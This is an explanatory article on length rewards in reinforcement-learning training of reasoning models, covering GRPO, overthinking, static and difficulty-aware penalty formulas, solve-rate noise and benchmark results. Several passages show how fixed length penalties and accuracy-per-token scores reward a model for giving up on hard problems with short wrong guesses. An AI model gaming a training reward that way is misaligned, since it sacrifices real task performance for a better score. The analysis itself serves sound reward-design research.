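# Static and difficulty-aware length rewards for reasoning models, and what they do to accuracy

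## Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and the cost of long answers

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. An ordinary chat model goes more or less straight to the answer, while a reasoning model first writes a long passage, called a chain of thought, in which it splits the problem into steps, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, credit these long chains for the results that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 achieved on olympiad mathematics and programming.

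Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers. Answers tend to grow longer as accuracy improves, and long answers are expensive to generate, so researchers have added a second reward for short answers. They disagree about whether that reward should treat every problem alike or penalise length less on hard problems.

### What a token costs

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers who use the model through OpenAI's API can't read those tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output. In November 2026, the price tracker ModelIndex.ai listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). At that output price, 500 reasoning tokens cost two cents and 20,000 cost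 80 cents. If the model hits its token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays without getting a visible answer, so OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

Longer answers also take more time, because the model generates tokens one after another. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft calculates the total time as the time to the first token plus the average time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose the first token takes half a second and each further one takes ten milliseconds. An answer of 500 tokens then takes about 5.5 seconds, and one of 20,000 takes about 200 seconds. As a rule of thumb, according to OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, halving the output may roughly halve the wait, while halving the prompt may reduce it by only 1 to 5 percent.

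### Overthinking

Not every token in a long answer helps. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the answer to 2 plus 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the answer after 39 tokens but generated another 862. Its full response contained 13 solutions, all giving 5, which included counting imaginary objects, checking by subtraction, solving a small algebraic equation, and doing the same sum in binary and in Roman numerals.

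This is overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as generating extra thought tokens that don't improve performance. To see whether the pattern held more widely, Chen and colleagues also ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of school and competition mathematics. Among the responses that contained a correct answer somewhere, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models used more tokens on harder problems but repeated themselves more on easier ones. On competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest.

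These figures probably overstate the waste. Chen and colleagues could identify the first correct answer because they had the answer key, which the model does not have. A second solution is also a check on the first, and in the remaining few percent of cases the first correct solution came later. The models studied are also old, and OpenAI describes its 2026 models as using fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

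*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that write disproportionately long reasoning chains for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. Shortening all chains uniformly would help with the first fault but might well make the second worse.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics suits this well because a program can compare the final answer with the known one and award 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer, not on the steps leading to it.

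The score alone is a poor guide to how strongly the algorithm should react, because a correct answer gives no new information if the model always solves the problem, but a lot if it nearly always fails. An older algorithm, PPO, handled this by training a second network of comparable size to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which takes less compute because it instead compares the model's own answers to the same problem with one another. At each training step, the model answers the same problem many times. Each complete sampled answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem at one step form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 16.

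GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better it scored than its group. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ rollouts,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how strong the push is.

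In a group of ten rollouts with two correct and no reward for length, the mean reward is 0.2. Each correct rollout is 0.8 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.2 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. This calculation divides by the full number of rollouts, as does the formula in *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.8 / 0.4 = +2, and a wrong one gets −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5, so each of the two successes gets a stronger push than each of the eight failures. If all ten rollouts were correct, or all ten wrong, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the rewards for that problem would not push the model in either direction.

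GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so the step that solved the problem and the fourth needless re-check are reinforced equally. The reward is 1 for any correct answer, so a 39-token solution to 2 plus 3 receives the same reward as a 901-token one.

A length reward is any part of the training reward that depends on how many tokens an answer uses, and a length penalty is a negative length reward. A static length reward applies the same rule at the same strength to every problem. A difficulty-aware length reward changes its strength, target or sign according to an estimate of how hard the problem is for the current model.

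Group sampling provides such an estimate with almost no extra compute. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) use the solve rate, which is the share of a problem's rollouts that are correct, and treat a high rate as a sign that the problem is easy. In the example above, the solve rate is 0.2. In the scheme used by He and colleagues, a problem is hard if its solve rate is 0.25 or below, easy if it is above 0.75, and partially solvable in between. The solve rate depends on the model as well as the problem, so the same problem can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one, or hard early in training and easy later.

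### The benchmarks

Four collections of mathematics problems recur in this research, from easy to hard:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set, all of which a middle-school student should be able to solve.
- MATH500 is a 500-problem selection from MATH, a larger set of high-school competition problems.
- AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, most often the 2023 contests.
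- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose 2024 and 2025 editions together hold just 60 problems.

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy and average length (mean tokens per answer) before and after a run that rewarded only correctness.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Tokens before | Accuracy after | Tokens after |
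|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.6% | 304 | 92.5% | 825 |
| MATH | 67.3% | 851 | 87.8% | 2,270 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 1,292 | 72.2% | 5,022 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.7% | 2,317 | 29.6% | 8,077 |

Accuracy rose on all four, and answers became roughly three to four times as long. The whole gain can't be credited to the extra length, because training also changed what the model writes. On GSM8K, at least, more than half of the 825 tokens were unnecessary, because a second run with a static length penalty reached the same 92.5% accuracy with 391 tokens.

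### Reading accuracy and length together

Accuracy and answer length mean little when reported separately. Training can make a model's answers arbitrarily short if wrong answers are acceptable, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many tokens the model used. Zhu and Li therefore name accuracy and the number of tokens as the two primary measures in this field.

A single score that divides accuracy by tokens can rise sharply when a model gives up on hard problems. Suppose a test has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, and a model solves all the easy problems at 500 tokens each and half of the hard ones at 8,000 tokens each. Its accuracy is 90% and its average length is 2,000 tokens, so it scores 45 percentage points per thousand tokens. If training leads it to write a wrong guess of 100 tokens for every hard problem, accuracy falls to 80%, but average length falls to 420 tokens and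 the score rises to about 190. A sensible improvement, such as halving the tokens on easy problems and leaving the hard ones unchanged, would keep accuracy at 90% and cut average length to 1,800 tokens, but would raise the score only to 50.

The same problem appears in published results. Over all eight benchmarks, Wu and colleagues report 51.3% accuracy at 1,009 tokens for the untrained 8B model and 65.5% at 3,546 tokens after GRPO. That is about 51 points per thousand tokens against 18, so this measure strongly favours the untrained model despite its lower accuracy. A less extreme case comes from their 4B model on AIME 2024. The run with a static length penalty scored 22.1% at 6,715 tokens, and the run without one scored 25.8% at 9,618. The penalised model has the better ratio (3.3 against 2.7) but solves fewer problems. However, the accuracy gap amounts to about one problem out of 30, which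 is weak evidence on its own, even with eight sampled answers per problem.

Some researchers square the accuracy before dividing, to give correctness more weight, and Zhu and Li list a score of this kind. Squaring narrows the gaps, but the less accurate model still scores higher in both cases from Wu and colleagues.

An equal-length comparison avoids the problem. It compares the accuracy of two trained models that use the same average number of tokens on the same problems, so a larger overall budget can't explain either model's lead. Researchers usually do this by training models with each method at several strengths and comparing the runs whose average lengths match. Models with the same average can still distribute their tokens differently. On the imaginary test above, a model could average 1,000 tokens by spending 1,000 on every problem, or by spending 250 on each easy problem and 4,000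 on each hard one. Difficulty-aware length rewards encourage the second distribution, on the assumption that it produces more correct answers.

Models with the same cap on length can still differ in average length. Xiang and colleagues tested models under limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Under the same limit, one model may finish far below it while another often reaches it.

Average length also depends on how the problems are weighted. Wu and colleagues weight their eight benchmarks equally, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024 count as much as all of GSM8K. Across those two benchmarks, their GRPO-trained 8B model averages 4,451 tokens if each benchmark has equal weight and about 986 if each problem does. Two models can have the same average length under one weighting and very different averages under the other.

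## Static length rewards

The most direct static length reward charges the same price for every token. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, write the total reward as

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \lambda \ell$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ is the token price.

The length penalty also applies to wrong answers. If the model never solves a problem, its rollouts' rewards differ only because of length, so training on that problem can only teach it to give shorter wrong answers. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Su and Cardie used this reward on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small open model already trained with reinforcement learning. For about 100 training steps, answers got shorter and accuracy stayed close to its starting level, but then both length and accuracy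 dropped sharply.

### Penalties near a limit, and cut-offs

Training runs usually have a maximum answer length, and an answer that reaches it stops in mid-thought and scores as a failure. According to *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, this adds noise, because a sound line of reasoning can lose its reward merely for being long. The recipe therefore phases the penalty in over a buffer zone just before the maximum. With a maximum of $L$ tokens and a buffer of $B$ tokens, the length reward is

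$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L-B \\ \dfrac{(L-B)-\ell}{B} & L-B < \ell \le L \\ -1 & \ell > L \end{cases}$$

The maximum was 20,480 tokens and the buffer 4,096, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is not penalized and one of 18,432 loses 0.5. Adding the penalty to a run that already had two other improvements raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41. The gain came from steadier training rather than brevity, since the rule treats answers of 500 and 16,000 tokens the same. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form, which it calls the standard length penalty, as the starting point for a difficulty-aware one.

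A cut-off drops the buffer and sets the limit far lower, so that it does shorten answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything after the first $L$ tokens before they score the answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They also state the limit in the prompt. They trained some models directly under a limit of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens, and took others through the limits in stages. At each stage they kept the checkpoint with the shortest answers, accepting a loss of up to a tenth of the original accuracy on older AIME problems.

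In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of reward with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They argue that the training algorithm, not the penalty, caused earlier accuracy losses. Early in training, none of the 16 rollouts earned a reward on about half of the problems, mostly because every answer ran over the limit. GRPO learns nothing from such groups of rollouts. Later, all 16 rollouts succeeded on close to 40% of problems, and these easy problems pulled the model towards very short answers.

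To fix this, they discard both kinds of uniform group and sample other problems until the batch is full. Without this step, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. They also scale advantages by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. This alone raised scores on AIME 2024 by about three points at roughly the same length. Finally, they loosen the cap on how much one update may raise a token's probability. The cap had mostly been limiting increases in the probability of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models use to switch to a new line of reasoning.

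The table gives average accuracy and length before and after training with a cut-off. Hou and colleagues average over four mathematics benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues over five. The R1-Distill models are small Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers.

| Source | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
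| Hou and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| Hou and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.7% | 56.7% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B | 68.0% | 69.7% | 7,747 | 2,405 |
| Liu and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.4% | 73.4% | 5,996 | 2,735 |

The R1-Distill models gained accuracy over their original versions while cutting length by two thirds, but the originals had never had reinforcement learning. Any further training on mathematics would probably have helped them, and that gain can hide the accuracy lost by shortening answers. DeepScaleR and QwQ had already had such training, and both lost accuracy. Nemotron kept its average but fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024, the hardest of its five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute that drop to public training data that was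 too easy for the model.

Besides the original models, Hou and colleagues compared their method with budget forcing, which interrupts an untrained model at the limit and makes it answer. Liu and colleagues compared theirs with released models from other length-reduction methods. They also ran their own recipe with several other length rewards in place of the cut-off. None of these gave higher accuracy at the same length. They only moved the model to a different point on the same trade-off curve, so part of what looks like a difference between rewards in this literature may be a difference between optimisers. (They trained a difficulty-aware version of the cut-off as well.)

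### Comparing correct answers with each other

A fixed limit needs someone to decide how long an answer ought to be. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by measuring each correct answer against the other correct answers to the same problem:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

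The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct rollouts. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the strength $\alpha$ also lies between 0 and 1. A correct answer of average length loses $\alpha/2$, while a shorter one loses less and a longer one loses more. Wrong answers get 0 whatever their length, so even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

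Arora and Zanette prove that maximising this reward does not reduce accuracy, assuming that the model can learn any distribution over answers and that each problem has a correct answer within its reach. Real training satisfies neither assumption exactly, and theirs lasted only 100 steps. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, R1-Distill-7B's answers on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 shrank from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, answers shrank so fast that accuracy fell more.

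They compared these models with the original, with the original stopped at various token limits, and with models fine-tuned to prefer their own shortest correct answers. They also trained with $\alpha$ = 0, the most useful comparison because it separates the effect of the length reward from that of the extra training. Answers on MATH500 and AIME got shorter even then, so the length reward doesn't explain all of the reduction. This form of reward is still used as a baseline, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests it on three models under the name RLOO-LP.

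### An easy and a hard problem under two rules

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and is always right, using 400 tokens in five rollouts and 800 in the other five. On a hard problem, it is right in two of ten rollouts, which use 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the eight wrong rollouts use 8,000 tokens each. The table shows the rewards under a fixed penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens and under Arora and Zanette's rule with $\alpha$ = 0.2.

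| Rollout | Tokens | Fixed token price | Correct answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 400 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Easy, correct | 800 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Hard, correct | 6,000 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Hard, correct | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Hard, wrong | 8,000 | −0.40 | 0 |

With the fixed penalty on length, the average reward on the hard problem is −0.20 per rollout. A wrong guess of 100 tokens would get −0.005, so the model does better by giving up. Under the other rule, a serious attempt gets 0.18 on average and a wrong guess gets 0.

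The two rules also differ in how strongly they favor short answers on easy and hard problems. With a fixed penalty per token, the shorter correct answer earns 0.02 more reward than the longer one on the easy problem and 0.20 more on the hard one. Under Arora and Zanette's rule, the gap is about 0.09 on both, because the rule divides by the spread of lengths, which is ten times as wide on the hard problem. In effect, each extra token lowers the reward a tenth as much on the hard problem as on the easy one.

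Solve rate has an effect of its own. If $p$ is the solve rate, the average penalty per rollout under a correct-only rule is

$$p \times \alpha \times (\text{average of } \sigma \text{ over correct rollouts})$$

This comes to 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 on the easy problem and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 on the hard one. The penalty is zero when the solve rate is zero. If only one rollout is correct, there is no other correct answer to compare it with, so there is no pressure towards a shorter solution. A correct-only penalty therefore affects hard problems less, even without an explicit measure of difficulty.

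This built-in leniency is limited, because once a hard problem has two or more correct rollouts, the rule favors shorter correct rollouts as strongly as it does on an easy problem. These figures are raw rewards, and converting them to advantages can change their relative size.

### The Kimi k1.5 reward and its side effects

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in 2025, had a length reward that also compares rollouts within a group but includes the wrong ones. As Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, each rollout gets a score

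$$s = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer receives $s$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $s$ if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so brevity earns it nothing but length still costs it. A weight then scales the result before it joins the reward for correctness.

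In the hard group above, the correct answer of 6,000 tokens is the shortest response and scores +0.5. If a wrong guess of 100 tokens replaces one of the failures, the guess scores 0 but sets a new minimum length. The correct answer now counts as long, and its score drops to 0.5 − 5,900/9,900, or about −0.1.

Kimi's developers added this reward only after ordinary reinforcement learning, because it slowed training when they used it from the start. Yuan and colleagues used it from the start on logic puzzles, with weights from 0.01 to 1, and answers shrank to a few words. Even before the answers got that short, they became less varied in wording, structure and meaning, which is bad for a method that learns by comparing different attempts.

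They then changed the reward in three ways. Only correct answers receive it or count toward the minimum and maximum. Any correct answer within a set distance of the shortest correct one (200 tokens in the logic runs) gets the full +0.5. The length reward switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls too far below the best so far.

Yuan and colleagues tested several static rewards in the same settings, which is unusual. For the runs that used the DeepScaleR project's training set-up, the table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average length at the last training step.

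| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 0.0% | 9 |
| Arora and Zanette | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Hou and colleagues | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48.0% | 1,700 |

The last three rows are close enough in length to compare their accuracy, and a gap of 12 points between two static rules is large. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the winning reward is the experimenters' own, Arora and Zanette designed theirs for short runs, and Kimi's was not meant for this stage of training. Still, the poor result for Arora and Zanette's reward shows that exempting wrong answers from the length penalty isn't enough to keep a long run stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) says that penalizing only correct answers improves stability but calls the reason an open question.

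### Budgets in the prompt

All these rewards fix the trade-off between length and accuracy during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, leave it to the user, by adding an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem and rewarding the model for obeying. For a requested length $n$, the reward for their L1-Exact model is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

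With their $\alpha$ of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. During training they drew the target at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, without regard to the problem. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Here "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses the whole budget gets 0.5, a shorter one gets more, and one that runs slightly over still scores higher than a wrong answer.

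L1-Exact missed its length targets by about 3% on mathematics. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1-Exact and L1-Max both scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, a budget-forcing method that can append "Wait" to keep a model reasoning. In a stricter comparison, L1-Exact scored about one point below the same base model trained with a 4,000-token maximum and no length instruction, while L1-Max matched it.

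Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the difference to how the models allocate tokens: L1-Exact uses its full budget even on easy problems, while L1-Max can use fewer tokens on them. This is plausible but can't fully explain the difference. In a test with short answers, L1-Max scored 46.2% at 720 tokens and L1-Exact scored 41.2% at 758, yet both divided their tokens among the four benchmarks in nearly the same way (L1-Max used 541 on MATH and 858 on AIME, and L1-Exact used 583 and 880). L1-Max had also trained for 120 more steps.

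### Rules that change during training

Some rewards go by the name "adaptive" although they treat all problems alike. After their fixed price led to collapse, Su and Cardie let the price follow the model's accuracy:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(\text{acc}_t - \text{acc}_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_t$ is accuracy on the current batch, $\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's accuracy before shortening, taken to be 0.62, and $\eta$ is 0.001. A batch with 72% accuracy raises the penalty per token by 0.0001, and one with 52% lowers it by the same amount. This reward, A-DLP, cut tokens by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than four points. On nearly all the test sets, it also beat checkpoints of comparable length from the run with a fixed penalty. The penalty started at 0.001 per token, which is very high, since an answer of 5,000 tokens, the initial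 average, loses 5 units of reward and a correct answer earns only 1. It reached zero by about step 100, so much of the method's stability comes from switching the penalty off in time.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, make the switch gradual. Their length reward, which they add to the reward for correctness with a small weight, is

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \min\left(\left(\frac{A_{\text{val}}}{A_{\text{target}}}\right)^{\beta},\ \frac{\ell}{\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

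where $A_{\text{val}}$ is accuracy on held-out problems and $A_{\text{target}}$ is a target that moves with the best accuracy so far. With $\beta$ = 128, the first term is about 0.001 when accuracy stands at 95% of the target and 0.28 at 99%, so length hardly matters until the model is almost there. R1-Distill-7B reached 82.8% on MATH with 271 tokens. The same model trained on correctness alone reached 82.9% with 557.

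A-DLP and AALC apply the same rule to easy and hard problems in the same batch. If accuracy drops because the model does worse on the hard problems, the penalty loosens for the easy ones too. Both methods are therefore static in the sense used here, as is the batch-accuracy switch of Yuan and colleagues.

### Same rule, different lengths

A static reward applies the same rule to every problem, but the resulting lengths can still vary. Of the rewards above, only L1-Exact encourages equal lengths, and only when the user sets the same target length in every prompt. Models trained with the others can write more on hard problems, and all of them do. They differ in which problems they cut the most tokens from.

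| Reward | Compared with | Cut on easier set | Cut on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | Same training, no length reward | 77% (GSM8K) | 22% |
| Li and colleagues, 7B | Same training, no length reward | 51% (MATH) | 10% |
| Hou and colleagues, 1.5B, in stages | Original model | 65% (MATH500) | 64% |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | Original model | 59% (MATH) | 76% |

The baselines and models differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods, but they do show where each reward shortened answers most. The first two rewards shortened them far more on the easier problems, much as a difficulty-aware reward is meant to do. Hou and colleagues' cut-off shortened answers on both sets by about the same proportion, and Liu and colleagues' cut-off shortened them more on the hard set. The last result makes sense given the limit of 4,000 tokens. Before training, the 7B model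 averaged 3,999 tokens on MATH and 13,241 on AIME, so a typical answer to a problem as hard as AIME's had to shrink by two thirds to earn any reward.

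## Estimating difficulty and building it into the reward

A limit of 4,000 tokens for every problem most restricts problems whose answers normally take 13,000. Making the reward more lenient on those problems requires an estimate of each problem's difficulty. Most difficulty-aware length rewards base this estimate on the rollouts that GRPO already samples.

### The solve rate moves with the model

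The solve rate in a group of $K$ rollouts, $\hat p$, estimates $p$, the chance that the current model solves the problem in one attempt. Anything that changes $p$ changes the difficulty. Learning raises $p$, and a tight token limit lowers it. When Liu and colleagues began training under DLER's 4,000-token cut-off, half of the problems had no successful rollout. By this measure those problems had maximum difficulty, though the model might have solved many of them with a higher limit. Lucky guesses also count as successes, so a multiple-choice question with four options has a solve rate of about 25% even if the model understands nothing.

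Because solve rates rise during training, a penalty that scales with them strengthens automatically. If the penalty on each problem is $\beta \hat p$, the average over a batch is $\beta$ times the batch's accuracy, so it rises from $0.4\beta$ to $0.7\beta$ as accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. A-DLP and AALC also tie the penalty to accuracy, but they use one accuracy figure for the whole model. With per-problem solve rates, if shortening lowers the solve rate on one problem, only that problem's penalty eases.

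The effect of a difficulty-aware reward also depends on the mix of training problems. Wu and colleagues trained their 8B model with CODA, which penalises length on easy problems and rewards it on hard ones, on two deliberately skewed datasets. One had about 8,400 easy problems from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, and the other had about 13,100 hard problems. The penalty soon dominated on the easy set while the bonus stayed near zero, and the reverse happened on the hard set. A difficulty-aware reward can therefore behave much like a static one if nearly all the training problems are equally difficult for the model.

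### Eight rollouts are a small sample

The solve rate in one group can be far from the true chance of success. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is about 18 percentage points with 8 rollouts, 12.5 with 16 and about 6 with 64.

A threshold turns these errors into wrong labels. The DR. SAF method in *Aware First, Think Less* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as mastered if the solve rate is above 90%. With 8 rollouts, seven correct answers make only 87.5%, so the model has to get all eight right. A problem with a true solve rate of 80% is therefore labelled mastered with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, while one with a true solve rate of 95% misses the label with probability $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. In a training set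 with equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, about a fifth of those labelled mastered at any step would have a true solve rate of 80%.

| Rollouts | Correct answers needed | 80% problem labelled easy | 95% problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 17% | 34% |
| 16 | 15 | 14% | 19% |
| 32 | 29 | 9% | 7% |

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts hardly helps with the problem that the model solves 80% of the time, because the rule then allows one failure. DR. SAF also has a special rule for solve rates below 10%, which with 8 rollouts means no correct answers. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time meets that condition in 17% of groups of 8.

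Noise does less harm if the reward varies smoothly with the solve rate. When the penalty is proportional to $\hat p$, overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel over many visits to problems of the same difficulty. With a threshold they don't cancel, because the 80% problem should never be treated as mastered, and no opposite error makes up for the times it is.

Even a proportional penalty is biased, because each rollout counts towards the solve-rate estimate that sets its own penalty. Suppose the true solve rate is 5% and a group of eight rollouts contains a correct answer. That answer alone brings the estimate to 12.5%, and the chance that some of the other seven are also correct raises the expected estimate to about 17%, so the rare successes on hard problems get a penalty meant for considerably easier ones.

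Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty signal can be noisy when groups are small or rewards are sparse, and suggest adding measures of the model's uncertainty.

### Labels, lengths, records and self-assessment

Human labels, such as the five levels in MATH, have no sampling noise and can be looked up without extra computation. But they measure difficulty for people, and they don't change as the model learns. In the DR. SAF paper, Chen and colleagues argue that a given model may still need long exploration to solve a problem labelled simple, and that a problem labelled complex may become routine for it halfway through training.

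A different model can supply the labels instead. For their hard dataset, Wu and colleagues used published records of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 128 attempts at each problem and kept the problems it solved less than 10% of the time. At that solve rate, 128 attempts give a standard error below three percentage points, but the estimates measure how hard the problems were for another model, and they stay fixed too.

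**Answer length.** Models tend to write more on problems they find hard. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, found that the average answer of R1-Distill-1.5B lengthened steadily as its solve rate fell, without any training to that end. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, rely on this tendency in their Powered Length Penalty, which needs no solve rate:

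$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\ell^{\gamma}} & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ = 4 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, a correct answer of 300 tokens gets 0.07 more reward than one of 600. A correct answer of 7,000 tokens gets only 0.008 more than one of 10,000, though the difference in length is ten times as large. Ling and colleagues contrast this with Arora and Zanette's rule, under which relative length matters about as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

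This reward is static by the definition used here, because its formula is the same for every problem. Its weakness is that slightly shortening a long answer barely raises the reward, even when the answer is long because of overthinking. QwQ's answer to 2 plus 3 was 901 tokens long, and near that length one token fewer adds about 0.00007 to the reward. Near 39 tokens, where QwQ first had the answer, one token fewer adds over a hundred times as much. The rule therefore gives a strong incentive to shorten an overlong answer only if some rollouts are already much shorter.

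**Past accuracy.** Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, consider a few rollouts too noisy and keep a running record for each problem. After each group, they update the recorded accuracy $h$:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,h + \eta\,\hat p, \qquad \eta = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } \hat p > h \\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the record is 50% and the model gets six of eight right, the record rises to 55%. If the model then gets two of eight right, the record falls to 53.5%. These partial updates smooth out lucky and unlucky groups, but the record rises faster than it falls, so it settles too high. With groups of eight, the record for a problem with a true solve rate of 50% settles at about 60%.

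A problem counts as hard if its record is below the dataset average. Hard problems get a stronger incentive for varied answers, so that the model keeps exploring. The length penalty applies only to correct answers, and only when the current solve rate is higher than the record. The penalty is a fixed weight times $(\ell - \ell_{\text{best}})/\ell_{\text{best}}$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\ell_{\text{best}}$ is the length of the shortest correct answer to that problem so far. If the shortest correct answer is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens loses half the weight. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of the field, covers HAPO, a method that also stores the shortest correct length.

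A record is only useful if the model sees the same problem several times. Luo and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems. The main CODA runs went through about 40,000 problems once, so there would have been no earlier passes to record.

**Self-assessment.** DR. SAF also asks the model to judge, before answering, whether it has fully mastered a problem. The model gets a bonus if its judgement agrees with the measured solve rate, with 90% as the threshold for mastery, and a penalty if it doesn't. After training, a user usually wants one answer, so there is no group from which to calculate a solve rate, but the model can still make its own judgement and write a short or long answer to match. The training signal for these judgements is as noisy as the solve rate, though. With groups of eight, a model that correctly judges a problem it solves 80% of the time as not yet mastered would be penalized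 in 17% of cases. DR. SAF's length reward depends on the measured solve rate and doesn't use the self-assessment.

### Penalties that scale with the solve rate

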